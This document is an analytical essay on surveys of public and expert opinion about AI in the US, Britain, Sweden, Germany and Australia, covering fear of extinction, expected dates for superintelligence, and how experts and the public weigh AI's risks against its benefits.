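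One possible reason is that President Trump has made AI development an economic priority and plays down talk of existential risk, which may make worry more attractive to his opponents and less so to his supporters. But conservatives have not become less worried, as they might have if they were simply following him. Two readings three years apart can't show whether liberals moved gradually or suddenly. People also choose these labels for themselves, so some of the change could come from a change in who calls themselves liberal.

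In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, as did 60% of Trump voters. If each group had about 700 members, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly five points before allowing for weighting, so the gap is probably real, though modest. The 17% who thought it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity were equally common in both groups.

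The parties differ more on other questions. In the September YouGov poll, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious, and AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. These questions cover jobs, the environment and the conduct of companies, on which the parties already disagree, so the answers may partly reflect older political divisions. Fear of extinction is still fairly bipartisan by the standards of American politics, since a majority of Trump voters see at least a moderate risk, but YouGov's trend suggests this may not last.

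### Misuse by people and AI that acts alone

People who fear for human survival may be thinking of humans misusing AI rather than of a superintelligence that escapes control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose AI that humans use to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Another 2% volunteered that neither would do harm, and 12% had no opinion.

Since 73% of respondents were concerned about survival and 52% were more worried about misuse, at least a quarter must have given both answers. For them, the danger to humanity may be a terrorist who designs a virus with a chatbot's help, or a government with automated weapons. People usually read extinction polls as votes on whether machines will turn against humans, which leaves this group out.

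The question somewhat favours misuse. Harm by people using AI covers a wide range, including fraud and fake videos that many respondents have already come across, while few have encountered an autonomous agent that did serious damage. Respondents also had to pick the greater worry, so the 52% includes some who are nearly as afraid of autonomous agents. Quinnipiac's result is therefore compatible with the CBS News finding that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own, because CBS News asked about that danger by itself.

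### Did opinion move, or only attention?

Quinnipiac has asked three times, twice before the September warnings and once after, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, when the sample was 1,397 adults, as HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports. At the end of September 2026 it was 53%. The large change happened well before Coxon resigned, and the two-point dip afterwards is too small to be evidence that the warnings changed minds.

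Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. Its trend tables show that over that first year the share answering yes stayed at 5%, the share answering no rose from 37% to 47%, and the share who didn't know enough to judge fell from 54% to 46%. Most of the growth in hostility therefore probably came from people who had previously held no view.

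The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the months just before the warnings. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed a probability panel in February and March and again in June and July. 1,241 people took part both times, so the researchers could compare each person's answers with those they gave four months earlier.

| Answer | February–March | June–July | Change, with 95% interval |
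|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| The government regulates AI too little | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

The intervals for the first two rows include zero, so the data are compatible with no change. Attention did not rise either. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the first wave and 76% in the second. Only opposition to data centres clearly grew, which shows that the panel could detect a change. It also fits Jain's argument about visible effects, since a nearby data centre is easier to see than AI's impact on the country over ten years.

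The totals were stable, but individual people's answers changed a lot between the two waves. For AI's expected impact on the country, the correlation between a person's answers in the two waves was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their position relative to everyone else. Some people probably changed their minds, in directions that cancelled out. Others may have had no settled view and answered a little differently each time, as one would expect on an issue people don't think about much.

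Neither series asked repeatedly about extinction, so that specific fear could have grown while general pessimism stayed level. YouGov's figures suggest that it had been growing before September. In late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, 36% of 1,110 adults were concerned that AI might end the human race. In the spring of 2026, 45% of a similar sample were. Each poll had a margin of error of about four points, which puts the margin for the difference at five to six points, so the nine-point rise is probably real. After its September poll, YouGov also described concern about AI as "rising quickly".

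This evidence suggests that Americans became more pessimistic about AI mainly between spring 2025 and spring 2026, and that the public was already uneasy when the September warnings came. The warnings brought the subject enormous publicity and may have increased fear of extinction in particular, but Quinnipiac's broader measure did not change. The simplest way to find out whether the warnings also made AI a voting issue would be to repeat The Argument's question about the top two issues and see whether the 6% has grown.

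### Britain and Australia

Unease about AI is also growing in Australia. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of Australians thought the potential risks of AI outweighed its potential benefits, up from 52% in 2024. Quinnipiac recorded an increase of about the same size in the United States, but over one year instead of two.

King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in the UK in April and found that 41% were afraid of AI and 24% thought it was positive for humanity. The 41% isn't directly comparable with the 45% of Americans who were concerned that spring about the end of the human race, because people can also fear AI for other reasons, such as its effect on their job, their children or their bank account. After the September warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing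 worry in Britain too, so the news seems to have reached people well outside the US.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention to a speculative future and away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Some add that this suits AI companies, because discussing the end of the world makes them look powerful and lets them avoid awkward questions about their current products.

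Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, then asked how much various dangers worried them. Because the assignment was random, the headlines probably caused any systematic difference between the groups.

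Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias or misinformation, which suggests that extinction stories do not distract people from those harms. In every experiment, participants were much more worried about the immediate harms than about the existential ones.

YouGov's spring poll found a similar pattern without an experiment. While 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race, 63% were very concerned about misleading fake video and audio, 54% about the erosion of privacy and 45% about the replacement of human jobs. The reinforcement of societal biases had the lowest share of the 15 harms on the list, at 37%, which was still twice the figure for extinction.

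People also still worried about present harms after the warnings. Ortutay and Sanders report that adults in AP-NORC's late-September poll were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. They also spoke to Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main worry was losing his job. He pictured self-driving trucks driving the interstate day and night.

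The experiments are strong evidence against the claim that fear of extinction makes ordinary people care less about present harms. They are weaker evidence about whether it draws media and political attention away from those harms. Participants read only a few headlines, far less than the weeks of coverage in September 2026, and they rated each danger separately, so they could give all of them the highest score. Newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time for hearings, so the critics could still be right that extinction takes attention that problems such as biased hiring software would otherwise get. Testing this would require counting articles, hearings and bills on each subject before and after a burst of warnings like the one in September.

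## When the public expects superintelligence

In mid-2023, US adults who expected superintelligence at all gave a median estimate of five years, or 2028. A year later, two-thirds of Swedish adults said that AI would never lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. The two publics may really differ, but much of the gap probably comes from what the researchers asked and how they counted people who answered "never".

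### The AIMS survey

The five-year figure comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute started in 2021 to track how Americans see AI, especially AI that might have feelings. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) describes the second wave, which covered 1,169 adults in April and May 2023. The supplement, conducted with 1,099 adults from May to July that year, added questions about extinction, regulation and the arrival of advanced AI. A third wave followed in November and December 2024. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the institute ran another wave and another supplement in 2025, but gives no results from them.

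The main samples came from opt-in panels and needed little weighting. The 2023 supplement had a design effect of 1.02, so its 1,099 interviews gave estimates about as precise as 1,082 unweighted ones would. The low design effect shows only that the sample resembled the population in age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income, the six traits the researchers weighted for.

To test how much the choice of panel matters, in 2024 the institute put the same questions to its usual kind of sample and to 1,510 people from Prolific, a recruitment platform popular with academics. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports significant differences on 82% of the questions. In the usual sample, 66% wanted to ban the development of sentient AI, compared with 57% on Prolific. Prolific members were also far more likely to have had a conversation with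 an AI (64% against 29%), but neither this nor demographic differences reliably explained the gaps in attitude. Both samples consist of volunteers, so it isn't certain which is closer to the public's actual views.

The researchers asked respondents to guess how many years from now the first AGI, human-level AI, superintelligence and sentient AI would exist. In the supplement, the median guesses were two years for AGI and five years each for human-level AI and superintelligence. In the main 2023 wave, the median guess for sentient AI was five years. Respondents read a definition of sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering, but were given no definitions of the other three terms.

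The forecast date for AGI was mid-2025, but nobody can say whether the forecast was right, because each respondent had their own idea of what AGI meant. The superintelligence forecast, for 2028, will have the same problem. The 2024 report contains no newer date for superintelligence.

The median estimate for the arrival of sentient AI fell from ten years away in 2021 to five in 2023, although the same report also describes the change as three years. The drop was not statistically significant. Because people tend to guess in round numbers, a small shift in answers can halve the median. If 49% say five years or less and the next higher answer is ten, the median is ten, but it falls to five if two people in a hundred switch from ten to five.

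A change in the answer codes could also have moved the median. In 2021 people typed 0 if they thought sentient AI would never exist and −1 if they thought it already existed. In 2023 the researchers swapped the codes. Someone who typed 0 to mean "no idea" was therefore left out of the 2021 median but counted in 2023 as thinking sentient AI already existed.

### What happens to people who answer "never"

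The AIMS medians leave out everyone who thinks the technology will never exist. Suppose eleven people guess how many years it will take for superintelligence to arrive. Seven of them answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and the other four say "never". The median of the seven numbers is five years. If "never" is counted as later than any number, the median of all eleven answers is 20 years. If four more people said "never", the median of all the answers would be "never", while the median of the numbers would still be five years.

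A median, unlike an average, can include "never" answers, because it only requires putting the answers in order, and "never" comes last. Leaving them out is also lopsided, at least for sentient AI, because people who thought it already existed were still counted, as zeros. In the usual 2024 sample, 17% thought that sentient AI already existed and 25% thought it impossible.

The Sentience Institute attributes its dates to "the median U.S. adult", but its medians exclude people who answered "never". They are a reasonable measure of when people who expect superintelligence think it will arrive. The median U.S. adult may expect it later than that or not at all.

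### Perceived threat and support for bans

Only nine of the 93 measures that Pauketat and colleagues compared between 2021 and 2023 changed significantly. One of the nine was perceived threat, which rose. This measure averages answers to three questions about whether AI may harm the respondent personally, people in the US and future generations. In the 2023 supplement, 48% of those with an opinion agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction.

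The supplement also asked about several bans. These are the shares in favour among people with an opinion:

| What the ban would cover | Support |
|---|---|
| AGI that is smarter than humans | 63% |
| Data centres large enough to train such AI | 64% |
| Sentience in robots or AI | 70% |
| AI-enhanced humans | 71% |
| Robot-human hybrids | 72% |

So more people supported banning enhanced humans and hybrids than banning machines smarter than humans. The researchers did not define either term, so it is hard to know what respondents had in mind. Someone with an AI-powered hearing aid or artificial leg could fit either description. The Sentience Institute presumes that respondents pictured something more futuristic, which seems likely, since very few people would want to ban hearing aids.

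All five items were statements to agree or disagree with, and a pair of questions in the supplement shows how much this format can inflate support. In that pair, 71% agreed with a statement in favour of regulation that slows AI development, and 37% agreed with a statement against such regulation. The two figures add up to 108%, so together they are at least eight points too high. Taking all eight points off support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI would still leave a majority of 55%. As in the polls on prohibition, though, respondents had no milder policy to choose instead.

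Answers also depend on the other questions in the survey. In the main survey, which focuses on the moral treatment of sentient AI, support for a ban on developing it was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. The supplement, which focuses on risk, found 70% support only weeks after the main survey found 62% in 2023. With samples of this size, an eight-point difference is probably too large to be chance.

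Support was much lower in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), where 31% of the US public agreed with government bans on AI that has subjective experience and 41% disagreed. Excluding everyone who took neither side, as the AIMS figures exclude people with no opinion, would raise support only to 43%. Support may have been lower because the same people could also back immediate regulation, and 66% did. "Subjective experience" may also sound less alarming than "sentience".

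### A forecast that fell due in 2026

In GovAI's 2018 survey, published in 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans how likely high-level machine intelligence was to exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. The survey's better-known result is that Americans saw a 50% chance by 2026.

Nobody answered a question about 2026. Zhang and Dafoe fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers, which gave that person's probability for every year. They then averaged the curves:

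F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

Here F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the technology exists by year t, and N is the number of respondents. The average passes 0.5 in 2026. Respondents gave no probabilities for years before 2028, so that date depends on the shape of the gamma curve before the first data point. The calculation also left out the survey weights. Zhang and Dafoe used this method to match an earlier survey of AI researchers, who had put the 50% point at 2061.

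Their definition requires AI to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, which is precise enough to check against the AI of December 2026. It excludes work that law or custom reserves for people, such as jury service.

AI meets this standard for most work at a computer, since most people can't program, translate Finnish or draft a contract at all. Current models can therefore meet it even though they fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. AI also beats professionals at some tasks. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

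The definition also mentioned "subtle common-sense questions" of the kind travel agents ask. AI comes close on these but is less dependable. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to get a question right on every repeated try and close variant. Most errors involved understanding images.

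AI most clearly falls short on physical work, which the definition includes. A chatbot can explain how to unblock a drain but can't unblock it. High-level machine intelligence in Zhang and Dafoe's sense has therefore not arrived, although AI can now do much of the desk work it covers. This doesn't make the public wrong, since a forecast of 50% is compatible with either outcome.

The public's date was 35 years earlier than the AI researchers', and part of that gap may come from the definitions. The researchers were predicting when machines would be better than all humans at all tasks, which is a stricter standard than the public's. GovAI doubts that this difference matters much, and cites a 2017 pilot survey that it says used the researchers' definition. But the definition it quotes from the pilot refers to "the intelligence of an average human being", which is a much easier standard, so the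 pilot can't show that the public would have given early dates for the harder one.

Zhang and Dafoe also asked whether people supported developing this technology. Thirty-one per cent did, 27% were opposed, 29% were neutral and 12% didn't know. Among those who took a side, about 47% were opposed, compared with the 63% who favoured a ban on smarter-than-human AI in 2023. Opposition has probably grown, though people may find AI that is smarter than humans more worrying than AI that beats the median person.

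### Sweden and a double question

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of a probability sample of adults in Sweden. Of the 4,046 people invited, first online and then on paper, 1,026 replied between June and October 2024. Because the response rate was 25.4%, people interested in AI may be overrepresented. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six developments, with no "don't know" option, and those who answered yes chose a time period. Unlike the AIMS medians, the published percentages include everyone who said "never".

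| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 10.9% | 61.3% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20.2% | 20.1% | 59.7% |
| AI that does all types of jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |
| Superintelligent machines that humans can't control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |

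Among all Swedish respondents, the median answer to when uncontrollable superintelligence will arrive is "never". Excluding those who answered "never", as the AIMS researchers do, would make the median about 15 years.

The last row is also hard to interpret because the question contains two claims. Respondents had to say whether AI would lead to "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control". A person could say no because they think superintelligence is impossible, or because they expect it soon and trust people to control it. The 66.1% combines these nearly opposite views of AI.

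A yes is clearer because it requires both beliefs. At least about 34% of Swedes therefore expect superintelligence, but the true share could be far higher. If 68% expected it and half of them thought humans would lose control, 34% would say yes, the same as if only 34% expected it and all of them thought humans would lose control. The dates are also ambiguous, because humans might control a superintelligence for ten years before losing control of it. Two separate questions would have solved the problem, one on whether and when superintelligence will exist and one on whether humans will be able to control it.

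More respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence (33.9%) than expected AI that can do every type of job as well as humans (28.4%). These answers can be consistent, because a machine could outthink everyone and still lack the manual skill to cut hair, and some people may feel that a robot could never really replace a priest or a nurse. Alternatively, the phrase about losing control may have prompted worried people to say yes without thinking much about what the machine could do.

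Only 3.1% of Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence within five years, while 49% of Americans in Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll expected superhuman AI, also within five years. The American question did not specify that the AI would be uncontrollable, and it was asked a year later, after respondents had been briefed. The two figures are therefore weak evidence that Swedes and Americans differ in their expectations.

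### What the dates measure

Fors Connolly and colleagues applied a statistical method to the Swedish data that sorts people by their pattern of answers, and found three groups. The largest, with 47% of respondents, mostly expected good outcomes, and only 11% of its members expected uncontrollable superintelligence. The second group made up 42% of respondents. In that group, 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence, and about 70% expected mass unemployment and a serious decline of democracy. The remaining 11% of respondents expected little change. People's answers about whether superintelligence will escape control do seem to go with a general hope or fear about AI, but the groups are not independent evidence of this, because the superintelligence question helped to define them.

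People who expected one development early tended to expect all of them early. Among those who expected both developments in a pair, the dates for uncontrollable superintelligence had a correlation of 0.53 with the dates for better living standards and 0.42 with the dates for medical breakthroughs. If the dates also reflected hope or fear, pessimists should have put the bad developments early and the good ones late. The dates seem instead to reflect a general sense of how fast AI is moving, or simply a habit of choosing answers near the top or bottom of a list.

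News could change that sense of speed, but the evidence for an effect is weak. ChatGPT appeared between the first two AIMS waves, but the fall in the AIMS median for sentient AI was not significant. The Swedish fieldwork overlapped with the 2024 Nobel Prizes for AI-related work, but that survey has only one wave. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of high-quality tracking studies as one of the main gaps in research on AI attitudes.

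The question format has a clearer influence. The AIMS researchers gave respondents an empty box in which to enter a number of years, and in the main survey respondents had to enter a special code to answer "never". The Swedish researchers first asked whether a development would happen at all, which makes "never" an easy answer. Even specialists' answers depend on the wording. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wrote in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) that their expert poll, first published in 2014, was meant to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions.

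Knowledge of AI seems to make little difference to how soon people expect advanced AI. Swedes who rated their own knowledge of AI highly gave slightly later dates for uncontrollable superintelligence (a correlation of 0.14), but their other dates did not differ significantly. In the 2018 US survey, people with computer science or engineering degrees put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%, compared with 54% for everyone else. Some people who know more about the subject also give early dates. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards.

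The median answer of 54% that Americans gave in 2018 may not show foresight, even though AI has since advanced much faster than the researchers' date of 2061 suggested. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and 54% is very close to that. If Zhang and Dafoe had asked about 2023 instead of 2028, many respondents might have given much the same number, and the public's date would have come out several years earlier.

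## How AI experts and the public differ on risk and benefit

AI experts expect much more good from AI than the general public does, but many of them also think it could end in disaster. In the largest survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. This makes it harder to argue that people fear AI simply because they don't understand it.

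### Pew's paired survey

The most direct comparison comes from *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025), a report by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. Pew put the same questions to 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and to 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The adults belong to a panel that Pew recruits by drawing home addresses at random. There is no comparable list of AI experts, so Pew looked up authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and invited those who lived in the US and confirmed that their work or research related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so some of these experts may never have trained a model. The experts' answers are unweighted and represent only those who replied.

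| Answer | Experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be positive | 56% | 17% |
| AI's impact on the US over 20 years will be negative | 15% | 35% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| AI is very or extremely likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |
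| AI is very or extremely likely to make humans happier | 22% | 6% |

More of the public than of the experts were unsure about AI's impact on the country, but this doesn't explain the gap. Leaving out those who were unsure raises the positive share to 60% among experts and 20% among the public, still 40 points apart.

Experts and the public largely agree about companies and government. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Most people in both groups had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (55% of experts and 59% of the public). Both groups were also very worried about inaccurate information, and only about one in ten in each group expected AI to be good for elections.

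Experts also disagree among themselves. Among male experts, 63% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 36% of female experts. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. Overall, 56% of experts expected a positive impact, which implies that roughly three-quarters of them were men. This imbalance could inflate the gap between experts and the public. With equal numbers of men and women, about 50% of experts would have been positive and the gap would shrink from 39 points to about 33, so gender accounts for only a small part of it.

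### How each group weighs risk against benefit

*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in Germany about what AI might do within ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. Each person saw 15 of 71 short statements and rated how likely each development was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

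The public sample was 1,100 adults from a commercial panel, chosen to resemble the German population. The 119 experts came from the researchers' own networks, author lists of journals and conferences, and referrals. Only 57 of the 119 described themselves as experts or recognised authorities, while 51 chose "well-informed" and 11 had basic knowledge.

On average, experts gave the statements a risk score of 19 and a benefit score of 15. The public gave them 35 for risk and −5 for benefit. Brauner and colleagues then used linear regression to find the formula that best predicted each person's overall judgment from their average risk and benefit scores:

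Experts: overall = −10.1 + 0.623 × benefit − 0.195 × risk

Public: overall = −3.6 + 0.703 × benefit − 0.361 × risk

Ten extra points of perceived risk go with an overall judgment about 2 points lower among experts and 3.6 points lower among the public. Ten extra points of perceived benefit go with a judgment 6 to 7 points higher in both groups. Both groups' opinions therefore depend more on how useful AI seems than on how dangerous it seems. Experts give risk about a third of the weight they give benefit (a ratio of 0.31), and the public gives it about half (0.51).

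The figure of a third is rough because the expert sample is small. The 95% interval for the experts' risk weight runs from about 0.08 to 0.31, so the true ratio could be from about an eighth to a half. The public's risk weight of 0.361 lies outside that interval, so the groups probably differ.

The public is more negative about AI than experts are mainly because it expects more risk and less benefit, rather than because it weighs the two differently. The public's average overall judgment was −19.7. Putting its average risk and benefit scores into the experts' formula gives almost the same number, −20.1.

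The weights also may not reflect deliberate weighing. Someone who dislikes AI in general may rate it as both dangerous and useless without considering risk and benefit separately. This seems to be more common among the public, whose risk and benefit scores correlated at −0.64, compared with −0.30 among experts. Experts were more willing to call the same development both useful and risky.

Ratings of individual statements show where the groups part ways:

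| Within ten years, AI… | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | 18 | 16 | 49 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |
| improves our health | 69 | 20 | −19 | 5 |

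Compared with the public, experts thought AI was much less likely to destroy humanity or escape control within ten years, but they were more likely to expect criminal misuse and favouritism towards certain groups. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so gaps of less than roughly 25 points could be due to chance. The gap on whether AI will become more intelligent than humans is just under that threshold, while the 33-point gap on how risky this would be is probably real.

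These scores are not probabilities, so a −20 from the public does not mean that people gave human extinction a 40% chance. When asked how good or bad it would be for AI to destroy humanity, the public gave an average rating of −43, while the experts gave −81. Many members of the public probably gave answers near the middle of the scale whatever they were asked, since it is hard to believe that ordinary Germans mind extinction less than academics do. The paper's text describes the public as the more negative group on this item, which contradicts its own table.

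### Could an AI have experiences?

Experts and the public are closer on whether AI could become conscious, at least when researchers define the term. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* compares 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues with 825 US adults, both surveyed in May 2024. The questionnaire defined subjective experience as having a point of view of one's own, with perceptions (such as sights and sounds) and feelings (such as pleasure and pain).

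| Median estimate | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an AI system has subjective experience now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that it will never happen | 10% | 25% |

Researchers and the public did not differ significantly in their forecasts of when a machine might feel something. Their answers about "never" did differ, with researchers more open to the possibility that it could happen.

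Other surveys seem to show the opposite. In the German study, the statement that AI will have "its own consciousness" within ten years scored −52 for likelihood among experts and −11 among the public. In Pew's survey, 40% of the public thought AI was very or extremely likely to think independently within 20 years, while 48% of experts called this unlikely. Neither question was about the same thing as the 2024 survey. "Thinking independently" could mean acting without instructions, and the German researchers left people to define consciousness. The gap may come largely from how each group understands these words.

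The groups do differ on which tasks an AI would need consciousness to do. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list for which most researchers thought so. Someone who shares the public's view would therefore have a reason to think that a competent AI therapist feels something, while most researchers would see no such reason.

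AI researchers and the public also differ on policy. Forty-one per cent of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, compared with 17% of researchers. Two-thirds of researchers opposed a government ban. Most of the public supported immediate regulation, while researchers were evenly split. But both groups would want to be about two-thirds sure that an AI had experiences before giving it any moral consideration, and neither was confident that anyone could tell whether it did.

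### Expert opinion before ChatGPT

For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts about superintelligence in 2012 and 2013. They asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions once human-level AI existed. The median answer was 10% within two years and 75% within 30 years. The 30-year figure was 90% among people who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, but 50% among the 100 most-cited AI researchers. People who attend such conferences presumably already take general AI seriously, so surveying them raises the average.

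The experts in the survey divided 100% between several possible outcomes, and on average they gave the bad ones a probability of one third. Brauner and colleagues misreport this as a third of the experts viewing superintelligence as bad or extremely bad. The average could be one third even if no expert expected a bad outcome, because every one of them could have given it a one-in-three chance.

In March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts about the risks of advanced AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) transcribed 42 of the interviews and used an AI model to extract the main objections. These included the beliefs that AGI was too far away to worry about and that people could always switch off an AI that behaved badly. As late as December 2024, Brauner and colleagues called AGI "largely speculative and fictional". That description is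 harder to defend now, given AI's recent results in mathematics.

### What 2,778 researchers said about extinction

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading venues. They asked about extremely bad outcomes in four ways to see how much the wording affected the answers.

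| Question, in substance | Respondents | Gave at least a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence will have an extremely bad long-run impact, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 38% |
| Future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| A variant of the question above | 655 | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI will cause extinction or such disempowerment | 661 | 51% |

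For the question with the lowest figure, respondents had to divide 100% between five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have led them to leave less for the worst one. The 51% should be no higher than the 47%, because a loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it may also arise because naming a specific cause can make a disaster easier to imagine. Three of the questions also included "disempowerment", so the results don't show that half of AI researchers give a 10% chance to everyone dying. Some may have been thinking of people surviving but no longer being in control.

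The median probability was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. For the question about future AI advances, the mean was 16.2%, well above the median of 5%, because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities.

Many of the researchers who worried about extinction were also optimists. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so about a third of all respondents held both views. If Pew's experts are similar, many of the 56% who expected AI to have a positive impact on the US may also have seen a real chance of catastrophe.

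In the same survey, 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. But 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so at least about 13% must have held both views. Seventy per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

They were more divided about speed. Asked which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 39% faster and 27% the current speed. A much larger share of US adults, 64%, told AP-NORC in September 2026 that AI was developing too fast, although three eventful years separate the two surveys.

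### Expert forecasts in 2026

More recent evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's monthly surveys, which track what members of the public and experts such as computer scientists and economists believe about AI. The surveys also include "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

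Experts thought it more likely than the public did that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed panellists between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The most common scenarios were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

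Panellists also considered a much larger disaster, in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, within five years. The institute asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

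| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress, median expert | Rapid progress, median expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Each column gives the risk in only one of the two worlds, so neither is an overall forecast. An expert who agreed with these numbers and thought the two worlds equally likely would put the overall risk by 2100 at 6%.

The same panel also expects rapid progress to bring the largest benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey from June and July 2026. The median expert expected US life expectancy, now 79 years, to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The forecast for annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 was 500,000 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow. Experts therefore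 expect risk and benefit to grow together, while members of the German public who saw more risk tended to see less benefit.

Panellists did not expect people to feel much better about their lives. The global average rating was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 to 5.6, however fast AI advances. Similarly, only 22% of Pew's experts thought AI was very or extremely likely to make people happier.

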